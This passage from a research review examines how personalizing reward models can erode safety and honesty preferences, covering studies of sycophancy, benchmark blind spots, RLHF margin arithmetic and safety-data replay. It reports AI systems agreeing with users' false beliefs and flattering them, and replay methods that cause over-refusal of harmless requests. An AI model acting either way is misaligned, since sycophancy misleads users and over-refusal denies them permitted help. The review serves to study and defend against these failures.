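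The study's main weakness is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad behavior. The study shows what a policy can learn from such users, but not how many real people are like them.

Training with no mention of honesty or approval can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the answers in real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five policies, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to answer in this style.

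Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. These averages are a better guide to the typical effect than the range of 10 to 30 points in the abstract.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the policies on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm policies also kept at least some of their safety training, since they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

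That last result matters for personalized reward models because safety tests, including the part of RewardBench that Dong and colleagues used, often consist largely of requests that are or sound dangerous. A model could keep its score on such a test while becoming more likely to reward a comforting falsehood. This is more plausible because training on empathy made Wu and colleagues' reward models better at favoring safe answers to trick prompts. But nobody has shown a reward model improving on trick prompts while also becoming more likely to reward falsehoods, and Ibrahim and colleagues studied policies trained to imitate answers rather than models trained to rank them.

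Written scoring criteria can introduce a preference for agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalized those that challenged them. The social harmony rubric favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A language model then scored answers using each rubric, in effect acting as a reward model, and the researchers trained a small Llama policy on those scores.

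For each of 20 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one policy with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. Policies trained toward values such as supportiveness agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for policies trained toward the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. A policy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, so emphasizing the values added only about 2 points to the rate from ordinary training. The gap between the opposing policies was 1.7 points halfway through training and was still widening when training stopped.

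The 20 values were also chosen because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The result therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often. It is most relevant to personalized reward models that write their own criteria for each user, as P-GenRM does. If such a model turns "likes encouragement" into a rule against correcting the user, it will score honest answers too low even though it hasn't forgotten anything.

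### Sycophancy without further training

A user's profile can make a policy more agreeable even when its weights stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 policies on synthetic users' messages, many of which contained a claim the policy should challenge. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every policy, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

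*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used context from real people. Over two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each. Jain and colleagues then gave five policies either a student's conversation history or a short memory profile made from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

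| Policy | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 5.1's result shows that a policy can receive personal context without becoming more sycophantic, at least on these questions. In the other models, personal details may not be the only cause of the increase. Jain and colleagues supplied the memory profiles with an instruction to personalize the answer, and that instruction could explain part of it. Long conversations containing nothing about the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

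The effect is less consistent on questions with definite answers. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared nine policies on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. For eight of the policies, personalization did not significantly change how often they agreed with a user's wrong answer, although it increased emotional validation in open-ended conversations. But *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes policies that answer factual questions in line with a user's history rather than the truth, and in *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that adding memory made assistants less resistant to sycophancy. The results may differ because exam questions usually have little to do with the user's life, whereas Hu and colleagues built their false claims around each user's profile.

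Approval training may not explain all sycophancy. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), language models also change their answers to match claims from sources other than the user. When the user and an outside source give different wrong answers, the models adopt the source's answer more often than the user's. Some sycophancy could therefore come from a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. If so, removing biased approval labels would only partly solve the problem.

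All these experiments tested policies. A reward model that reads a profile before scoring answers might be affected in the same way, but it might not, because it compares answers that already exist. If it is affected, withholding the profile when it judges factual accuracy could be enough to fix the problem.

### The missing before-and-after test

No published study appears to have measured a personalized reward model's honesty before and after tuning. Dong and colleagues' safety scores mostly concern dangerous requests. Bhandari and colleagues found that honesty improved when they trained for instruction-following, but they tested a policy rather than a reward model, and the labels for that later training came from a general dataset rather than one user.

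Personalized RewardBench can't be used to test this either. Ma and colleagues had annotators check its answers for factual errors and regenerated the ones that failed, which removed the false answers needed to test judgments of honesty.

Shapira and colleagues' method could offer a fairly easy way to test whether personalization weakens a reward model's preference for honesty. A developer would collect prompts in which users state false beliefs, write an agreeing and a correcting answer to each, and score both with the general reward model and the personalized copy. If the copy favored the agreeing answer on more prompts, tuning would have weakened its preference for honesty. Scoring the answers with and without the user's profile would show how much of the change came from context. The test should also include prompts in which the user is right, because otherwise a reward model that always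 favored contradicting the user would get a perfect score.

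## How can lost safety preferences be detected, and do they affect the assistant?

A developer can check whether personalization damaged a reward model by using the model to score the same answers before and after tuning. Whether the check works depends on which answers it includes and what the developer records about them.

### What RewardBench 2 misses

The most convenient test is a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In every area but the last, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. A reward model earns a point when it gives the good answer the highest reward, so guessing scores 25% on average.

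In each of the 450 safety items, the good answer at least partly declines a harmful request, and the other three answers comply. A reward model that always favored refusals would get a perfect score, so the safety score can't reveal over-refusal.

The score also doesn't measure how strongly a reward model prefers the refusal. A model that gives the refusal a reward of 30 and each harmful answer −7 would score one point, the same as a model that gives the refusal 0.1 and each harmful answer −2.9. The second pair of rewards are the averages that Puri and Prakash measured for sound and harmful advice after politeness training.

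Margins do affect the score on questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. On these questions, the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. But if all rewards shrink by the same factor, both gaps do too, and the score stays the same. The two Llama copies that Puri and Prakash trained on harmful advice gained 0.8 and 2.6 points on this part, although their reward scale had collapsed.

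Those copies also show a more serious problem with overall benchmark scores. On subjects outside their training data, they preferred the harmful advice in 86% and 97% of pairs, yet their overall RewardBench 2 scores fell by only about 5 points, to 78.5% and 79.0%. A developer choosing by overall score would pick either inverted model over the original Qwen reward model, which scored 77.9% but made no errors on the same advice.

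Even the safety score stayed fairly high, probably because its items test whether a model prefers refusing bad requests and don't cover whether it prefers sound advice in reply to innocent ones.

### A before-and-after test

A better test would use a fixed set of pairs that the developer writes before tuning and never trains on. The general reward model and the personalized copy would both score every answer. The pairs should cover different kinds of damage:

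| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer | What errors would indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous request | Declines or gives only safe information | Complies | Weaker preference for refusing |
| Innocent question | Sound advice | Plausible but harmful advice | The damage RewardBench 2 missed |
| User states a false belief | Corrects it | Agrees | Sycophancy |
| User states a true belief | Confirms it | Contradicts it | A habit of contradicting users |
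| Harmless request that sounds dangerous | Helps | Refuses | Over-refusal |

Each kind should include pairs inside and outside the user's domain. The politeness copy made far more errors on medical pairs than on most others, and an average over all subjects would have hidden how high that error rate was.

Some pairs should also set safety against the user's taste, for example a curt safe answer against a charming harmful one for a user who likes charm. These pairs show whether safety still outweighs style, whatever scale the rewards are on. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that rewriting answers in a more positive tone made a general reward model more likely to rank them wrongly, so even an unpersonalized model may fail on some of these pairs.

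The policy that the reward model will train should write some of the test answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark's answers can be misleading if the policy writes very different ones.

The developer should record the winner and both rewards for each pair, so that the test can also compare margins with their spread. The lowest margins matter too, because those pairs will flip first.

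Comparing results pair by pair can reveal losses that an overall score hides. Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a small reward model with 435 million parameters. Developers had trained the earlier version on summaries and general instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF. On the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. That looks like plain improvement, but it combines gains and losses:

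| Earlier version | Later version | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |

The later version did worse than the earlier one on about one pair in twelve, even though it had trained on these pairs. It misranked about one in seven of the pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly.

Some of those reversals may be corrections. When Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the pairs, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but on only 47% of the reversed ones, so noisy labels explain part of the 8%. The training in that study was also meant to *improve* safety, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how many pairs personalization would reverse. A safety test should use pairs whose labels several careful readers agree on, so that a reversal clearly counts as a loss.

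They also measured how many points each quality adds to a reward when the other labeled qualities stay the same. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09 points after the HH-RLHF training, while eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The same calculation on a personalized reward model could show safety's effect on the reward shrinking relative to tone's before any ranking changes.

Pair-by-pair comparison needs little extra infrastructure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page already offers item-by-item results for 188 models.

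### How many pairs are enough?

Finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. If a reward model gets a fraction p of all safety pairs wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Puri and Prakash's original models made no errors in 799 pairs, which is good evidence that their overall error rate was low, plausibly no higher than about 0.4%. But the test had only about 100 pairs per subject, so the error rate in medicine alone could still have been 3%.

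Small error rates in a reward model can matter because a policy in training produces more of whatever scores well. An answer that the reward model wrongly favors can therefore become common.

The problem is larger for a service that tunes a separate reward model for each of 10,000 users, because finding no inversion in one user's model doesn't rule it out in the others. If the service tested 300 randomly chosen models and found none inverted, up to 1% of all its models, or 100, could still be inverted.

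Testing every model is possible but not trivial. RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical eight-billion-parameter model, so testing 10,000 of them would take about 1,300 hours, and the service would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained a model. Some acceptable models would also fail by chance. Suppose every model has an acceptable error rate of 1%, and the service flags any model with four or more errors in 100 pairs. If different models make their errors on different pairs, about 180 of the 10,000 would be flagged and need a second test with new pairs.

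A first check based on margins needs fewer pairs, because every pair contributes information even when the model ranks it correctly. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, politeness training reduced the average margin from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each average is about 0.2, so a drop that size would be obvious. A service could therefore screen every user's model on 100 pairs and run the full test only on models whose margins have shrunk. This screen would miss a model that keeps wide margins on most pairs but fails badly on one narrow topic.

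Some designs, such as LoRE, need much less testing. A service could test LoRE's few shared basis functions instead of every user's model, because no user's weights can reverse a ranking that all the basis functions give.

### From the margin to the policy's answers

How much a smaller margin matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. RLHF usually trains the policy to maximize average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the policy as it was before RLHF. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

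Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one safe and one harmful. Let q be the reference policy's probability of writing the safe answer, p the trained policy's probability, and m the safety margin. Apart from a constant, training maximizes

p·m − β [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(m/β).

The best policy multiplies the starting odds of a safe answer by exp(m/β). With more than two answers, the best policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy.

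The table applies this to the average margins from Puri and Prakash's Llama reward models, with β = 10. The last two columns show how often the trained policy would write the harmful answer if the starting policy wrote it half the time or 1% of the time.

| Reward model | Margin | Change in odds of the safe answer | Harmful answers, starting at 50% | Harmful answers, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
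| Original | 37.1 | × 41 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Politeness | 3.0 | × 1.35 | 43% | 0.7% |
| Harmful medical advice | −2.6 | × 0.77 | 56% | 1.3% |
| Harmful financial advice | −3.6 | × 0.70 | 59% | 1.4% |

If the safe and unsafe answers start out equally likely, the odds of the safe answer become 41 to 1 with the original reward model but only 1.35 to 1 with the politeness copy. At this β, losing the original model's wide margin does more damage than the further change to preferring the unsafe answer. A policy that starts out safe mostly stays safe in every case, because the reward model is too weak to move it far in either direction.

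These results depend heavily on β. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their training runs, though with different reward models. With a penalty that weak, the sign of the margin matters far more than its size. A margin of 3 would multiply the odds of the safe answer by e⁶⁰, so the best policy would almost never give the harmful answer, while a margin of −2.6 would make it give the harmful answer almost every time.

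Real training stops well before it reaches the best policy, so the size of the margin can still matter by affecting how fast the policy improves. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives similar rewards to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3. If the developer leaves the rewards on their original scale, shrinking all margins by a factor of 12 cuts the variance by a factor of about 150 and raises the bound roughly fivefold.

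### When shrinkage cancels out

Developers commonly rescale rewards during training, for instance by subtracting a batch's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If personalization has multiplied every reward by some constant c, the rescaled reward is

(c·r − c·mean) / (c·standard deviation) = (r − mean) / (standard deviation),

so the shrinkage disappears. Choosing the best of several answers isn't affected either, because it depends only on their order.

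Rescaling can't restore a safety preference that shrank more than everything else, as it did in the politeness copy. Rescaling that copy's advice margins to their original spread would raise their average only to about 18. With β = 10 and even starting odds, the policy would favor the safe answer about 6 to 1 instead of 41 to 1.

Rescaling also makes wrong rankings do more damage. In a batch of two answers to one prompt, the higher-scored answer is always rescaled to +1 and the other to −1. If the reward model slightly prefers the harmful answer, training pushes the assistant towards it as hard as if the preference were strong.

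Shrinkage matters more when the developer adds the reward to something else with a fixed weight. One example is reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy's weights alone and steers it as it writes. Each candidate next token gets the score

log π(token) + λ · r,

where λ is a fixed weight and r is the reward for the text up to and including that token. Consider a simplified version that chooses between whole answers, with λ = 0.1 and a policy that is five times as likely to write the harmful answer as the safe one. The harmful answer starts ahead by log 5 ≈ 1.6. A margin of 37 adds 3.7 to the safe answer's score, so it wins. A margin of 3 adds only 0.3, and the harmful answer wins, even though both reward models rank the two answers correctly.

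Shrinkage can also cause dilution when a developer adds several rewards together. Safety loses influence if the shrunken reward model is the one that favors it, but gains influence if safety comes from a separate model and only the personal reward has shrunk.

### Does a reward model's accuracy predict behavior?

In experiments, a reward model's test score is less closely related to the behavior it produces than the arithmetic above suggests, and the strength of the relationship depends on how the developer uses the reward.

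Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench 2 scores predicted these results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Nine reward models with scores between about 50% and 69% produced policies with nearly equal averages on nine general tests, from 59.5 to 60.7, compared with 54.1 before training. A reward model that scored 73%, but was built on a different language model from the policy's, raised the average only to 54.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF.

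The gap is also wide for personalized reward models. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several of them with reward-guided decoding and measured "policy accuracy", which is how often the combined score of policy and reward ranks the user's preferred answer first. On Reddit TL;DR, the ranking of methods by reward-model accuracy was only weakly related to their ranking by policy accuracy. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on the policy's size. One method, with a small separate network for each user, predicted 77% of users' choices, but its policy accuracy with the largest policy was only 55%, below the 65% that the policy reached with no reward model.

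Rezk and colleagues then compared the steered policies' writing with the users' own. Each policy titled a research abstract in its author's style, and ROUGE-1 measured how many words the generated title shared with the author's. A seven-billion-parameter policy scored about 46 whether it was steered by a general reward model with 85% accuracy or a LoRE model with 66%. It scored 45.5 with no reward, and 48.9 when its prompt contained relevant examples of the user's preferences.

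The general reward model rated the title it had steered above the unsteered one 99.9% of the time. A safety check on a policy therefore needs a different judge, because checking the policy with the reward model that steered it is almost useless, much like OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to check a model trained on them.

This study measured style, not safety, and reward-guided decoding is unusually demanding because the reward model has to score unfinished text. Still, the results suggest that a drop in the reward model's safety score may not make the assistant less safe, and that an unchanged score doesn't guarantee the assistant is as safe as before.

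Reward models also seem to be poor at predicting which training data will keep a policy safe. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned policies on harmless answers and on the same answers rewritten as structured lists. Llama-3 gave unsafe replies to 4.4% of harmful questions before fine-tuning, 15.3% after training on the original medical answers, and 4.5% after training on the restructured ones. Yet four of five leading open reward models gave most of the restructured answers lower scores than the originals.

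Li and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that reward models often fail to reflect human preferences about safety. Both versions of each answer were harmless, so they never tested whether the reward models score safe answers above harmful ones. A reward model can score an answer's quality correctly without predicting how training on that answer will affect a policy. The scores still gave some indication of that effect, since policies trained on the 4,000 highest-scored medical examples were always safer than those trained on the 4,000 lowest-scored.

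### Can an inverted reward model corrupt a policy?

Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against their inverted reward models, and they acknowledge that they only infer the danger to policies. They consider it plausible because another team found that rewards from a prompted language model could make open-weight policies misaligned after a short warm-up. In the Hummer experiments, specialized reward models made policies slightly more harmful, but those reward models had barely preferred safe answers to begin with.

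Malik and colleagues come closest to a direct test, though they measured general ability instead of safety. As a control, they deliberately trained some reward models on data with flipped labels and used three of them to train policies:

| RewardBench 2 score (chance is 25%) | Policy's average on general tests (54.1 before training) |
|---|---|
| 42.0% | 56.4 |
| 21.9% | 54.2 |
| 6.1% | 38.0 |

The reward model that scored close to chance left the policy almost unchanged. The one that scored far below chance, and so consistently favored bad answers, lowered the policy's score by 16 points. An inverted reward model can therefore seriously damage a policy, at least when the inversion covers nearly everything the reward model judges.

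Inversion after personalization would probably be narrower. Puri and Prakash's harmful copies still ranked most RewardBench 2 items correctly. A policy that already refuses harmful requests may also rarely write the answers that such a copy would wrongly reward. A researcher could measure the effect by training identical policies with the original reward model, the politeness copy and an inverted copy, each with and without rescaled rewards, and having an independent judge compare their advice.

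## Does replaying safety data preserve safety preferences?

Developers who expect personalization to weaken safety preferences can mix safety data from earlier training into the new training data. Policies tuned with this replayed data stay much safer than policies tuned without it, but they often refuse more harmless requests. No published study appears to have tested replay on a personalized reward model, so the method has to be adapted from work on policies.

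A developer can replay stored examples in two ways. One is to supply a good answer to each prompt, such as a refusal of a dangerous request, and train the model to write it. The other is to record the earlier model's outputs and train the new model to reproduce them, which is a form of distillation. The choice matters most where the earlier model had faults, because supplied answers can correct those faults, while distillation tends to preserve them.

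### What each signal does to a policy

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested the two signals separately. They tuned two policies, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, first on writing code, then on summarizing German texts, and then on answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 training examples plus the same 500 replay examples. The replay examples included 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers.

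The training loss was

L(task) + β · L(supplied answers) + α · L(original outputs).

The β term is the ordinary loss on the supplied answers. The α term is the average squared difference between the tuned and original models' scores for every possible next token. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gave four training variants.

The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Harmful compliance is the share of 240 harmful requests that the policy helped with. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it refused on two public test sets, OR-Bench-hard and XSTest.

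| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal (OR-Bench-hard) | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal (OR-Bench-hard) | Llama: over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
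| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

On Mistral, supplied answers cut harmful compliance by 51.1 points compared with the original model but raised over-refusal by 53.4. Distillation cut harmful compliance by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Llama shows the same contrast, most clearly on XSTest, where supplied answers raised over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9% and distillation left it almost unchanged.

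Distillation therefore kept each policy close to where it started, so it also preserved the policies' existing flaws. Mistral still helped with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard.

Mistral's shift under supplied answers is surprisingly large, given that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused, so the stored refusals didn't correct any mistakes on those requests. They seem to have taught the model to refuse more often in general, on both harmful and harmless requests.

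Adding distillation to the supplied answers helped Llama more than Mistral. Llama's over-refusal on XSTest fell by more than half, and its harmful compliance stayed about the same. Mistral's over-refusal fell by 6 points, but its harmful compliance rose by a similar amount.

Without replay, the damage depended heavily on task order. Across all six possible orders, Llama's final harmful compliance ranged from 20% to 52%, and Mistral's from 58% to 76%. When science questions came first, they raised Llama's rate to only 10%, but when they came last, its final rate averaged 48%. With both signals, the final rate was 6% to 9% for Mistral and 1% to 2% for Llama in every order. If reward models behave similarly, a clean safety test after a user's first batch of preferences is weak evidence about the effect of the third.

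Replay did little harm to performance on the new tasks. Mistral's average code score, for example, stayed between 53 and 54 with or without it. A developer who checked only harmful compliance and task scores would therefore miss replay's main drawback, over-refusal.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the direction in the policies' internal states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Mistral, distillation left this direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity to the original of 0.976), while training on supplied answers rotated it much further (0.718). Yet the policy trained on supplied answers was far safer, so closeness to the original internal states is a poor substitute for testing behavior.

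The contrast between the signals persisted across three random seeds for one task order and in a smaller check on a Gemma model. But automated judges produced all the scores, and the study used only one replay set size, so it can't show how the downsides change with the number of stored examples.

### One round of tuning and several

*Unforgotten Safety* tested Dark Experience Replay, the method used in the distillation row above. A LLaMA-2-7B policy was given safety training on 10,000 examples, then trained on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Without replay, it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests afterwards. When 250 stored safety examples were replayed, it complied with 0.5%, and its mathematics score was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. On a code dataset, replay cut harmful compliance from 46.4% to 0.5%.

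Replay appeared to increase over-refusal substantially in these experiments. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the policy refused 14.4% of harmless requests with replay and 1.3% without it. But this comparison may exaggerate replay's effect, because ordinary fine-tuning can make a policy refuse less than it originally did, as the Llama results above show. Some of the 14.4% could be over-refusal that the policy already had after safety training.

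In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that replay protected much less over a longer series of domains. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Their safety score averages measures of refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The original policy scored 91.4.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
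| No protection | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor combines three protections. It removes the part of each update that would move the weights in directions important to safety, it distills the previous model's outputs on 500 safety examples, and it replays safety data only if the refusal rate on a separate test falls below 95% of its original level. Most of the gain came from the first protection, which raised the score after three domains from 43.6 to 82.4. Distillation added 1.3 points and triggered replay added 1.5.

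Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that mixing in safety data isn't enough. Their result is hard to reconcile with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's, where supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance at about the same mixing rate. The two studies differ in that Guo, Wu and Yiu's safety score also covers truthfulness and bias, which stored refusals may do little to protect. Their safety data also comes from a different source, a public collection called BeaverTails. None of SafeAnchor's eight benchmarks measures over-refusal, so whether it leads models to refuse more harmless requests is unknown.

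### When the original safety data are unavailable

Developers who personalize an open model rarely have its safety training data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tried replacing these data with examples written by the model itself. They prompted the model to write safety-related requests, removed duplicates and irrelevant requests, and had the model answer the rest. A second model flagged unsafe answers, which Fang and colleagues replaced with safe ones. These examples made up 10% of the data for later fine-tuning.

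The next table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged over five tasks.

| Policy | No safety data | BeaverTails | Self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

OLMo2 is the only one of these policies whose developers released the original safety data. Replaying those data gave 0.60%, about the same as the self-generated examples. In three of the four policies, mixing in BeaverTails made harmful answers far more common than using no safety data. This may partly explain why safety mixing did so poorly in the SafeAnchor comparison, although the two teams may have selected different examples from BeaverTails.

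Correcting the policy's own mistakes mattered more than the rest of the filtering. Llama 3 gave harmful answers 4.99% of the time when the flagged examples were removed, and 0.58% of the time when they were kept with corrected answers. But one of the flagged examples was a request to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider harmless. Training a policy to refuse such requests could easily cause over-refusal, which Fang and colleagues did not measure. They measured only harmful answers and task accuracy.

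In a toy experiment with a language model, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying examples the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting of earlier tasks. A reward model can't write its own examples, because it outputs only a number. A developer could instead have a policy write several answers to each safety prompt and have the original reward model score them. Distillation needs only those scores, so the developer wouldn't need human labels.

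### A replay loss for reward models

The following loss carries both signals over to a reward model. It is a construction, and no published experiment appears to have tested it for safety:

L = avg_user[−log σ(m)] + β · avg_stored[−log σ(m)] + α · avg_stored[(m − m₀)²].

Here m is a pair's current margin, and m₀ is its margin before personalization. The first average is over the user's preference pairs, and the other two are over stored safety pairs.

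The first term only fits the user's preferences. The β term preserves the *ranking* of the safe answer above the harmful one, and can correct a ranking that was originally wrong. The α term preserves the *size* of the original margin, even if the original ranking was wrong.

The table compares the two protections at several margins, with β = 1 and α = 0.01. Three of the margins are averages for Puri and Prakash's Llama reward model before tuning (37.1), after politeness training (3.0) and after training on harmful medical labels (−2.6). The "push" is how strongly each term raises the margin during training.

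| Current margin | β term: loss | β term: push | α term: loss | α term: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 11.6 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 13.8 | 0.74 |
| −2.6 | 2.67 | 0.93 | 15.8 | 0.79 |

The β term alone does almost nothing to stop a safety margin from falling from 37 to about 5. Suppose training on the user's pairs pushes the margin down with a constant strength of 0.1. The β term balances this push at a margin of 2.2, where 1 − σ(m) = 0.1. The α term balances it at a margin of 32.1, where 0.02 × (37.1 − m) = 0.1. Both margins still rank the safe answer higher, but only the α term preserves most of the original margin.

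Distillation is less attractive where the original reward model was wrong. For example, if it preferred the flattering answer by 2 points on a false-belief pair, then m₀ = −2, and the α term alone would keep the margin there. With both terms at the weights above, and no effect from the user's pairs, the margin settles at about 2.3, so the honest answer scores higher. If α is 1 instead of 0.01, the margin settles at −1.6 and the flattering answer still scores higher. The balance between β and α therefore determines whether replay corrects old mistakes or preserves them.

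The α term also penalizes increases in a safety margin, which rarely need preventing. Puri and Prakash propose, but haven't tried, a penalty on shrinking margins that would apply only when a margin falls below a chosen level. This penalty could replace the α term here.

Margin distillation might also counteract the reward-centering penalty in Puri and Prakash's experiment. A model could still satisfy that penalty by lowering all rewards equally, but shrinking the gap between safe and harmful answers would increase the distillation loss.

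This loss takes very little extra storage because it needs only one old margin per pair. Distilling a policy requires a score for every possible next token at every position in the stored answers.

The closest test on reward models concerns ordinary RLHF rather than personalization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new preference labels, training a reward model and using it to train a policy. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far led to much better policies than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from every round.

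This supports keeping old preference data, but it is weak evidence about forgetting. Wolf and colleagues restarted the reward model from the same initial weights in every round, so it had no earlier preferences to lose. Keeping all the old data also gave the model more training data than the alternatives did. They also measured the policies' general quality, not their safety.

*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a reward model that scores generated images. Its developers continued training it from its earlier weights on preferences about newer images, restricting the updates to limit forgetting. They used neither replay nor safety pairs.

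### Over-refusal in a reward model

Because a reward model only scores responses, over-refusal here means scoring a refusal above a good answer to a harmless request. If someone asks how to kill a process on their computer, and "I can't help with that" gets a higher reward than the correct command, a policy trained on those rewards will learn to refuse.

If every preferred answer in the stored pairs is a refusal, the model can lower its loss by rewarding refusals whether or not the request is harmful. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models learned to do this.

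Replay may harm a reward model less than a policy if the reward model starts with wide margins. A policy's loss on a replayed refusal rarely reaches zero, because many other wordings are possible, so the policy keeps learning to refuse. A reward model that already prefers the refusal by 37 points has almost no loss on that pair, so it learns almost nothing from it. Replay would affect it noticeably only as the margin approached zero. A reward model with narrow margins would keep learning from the replayed refusals and would be at greater risk of harm.

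Including harmless requests with helpful answers in the replay set should reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared replay sets with 30% and 50% of such examples, using both signals on Mistral in two task orders. With the higher share, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 59% to 48% in one order and from 65% to 50% in the other, but harmful compliance rose from 8% to 14% and from 7% to 8%, respectively. The best share could be different for a reward model, because its stored pairs compare two answers directly.

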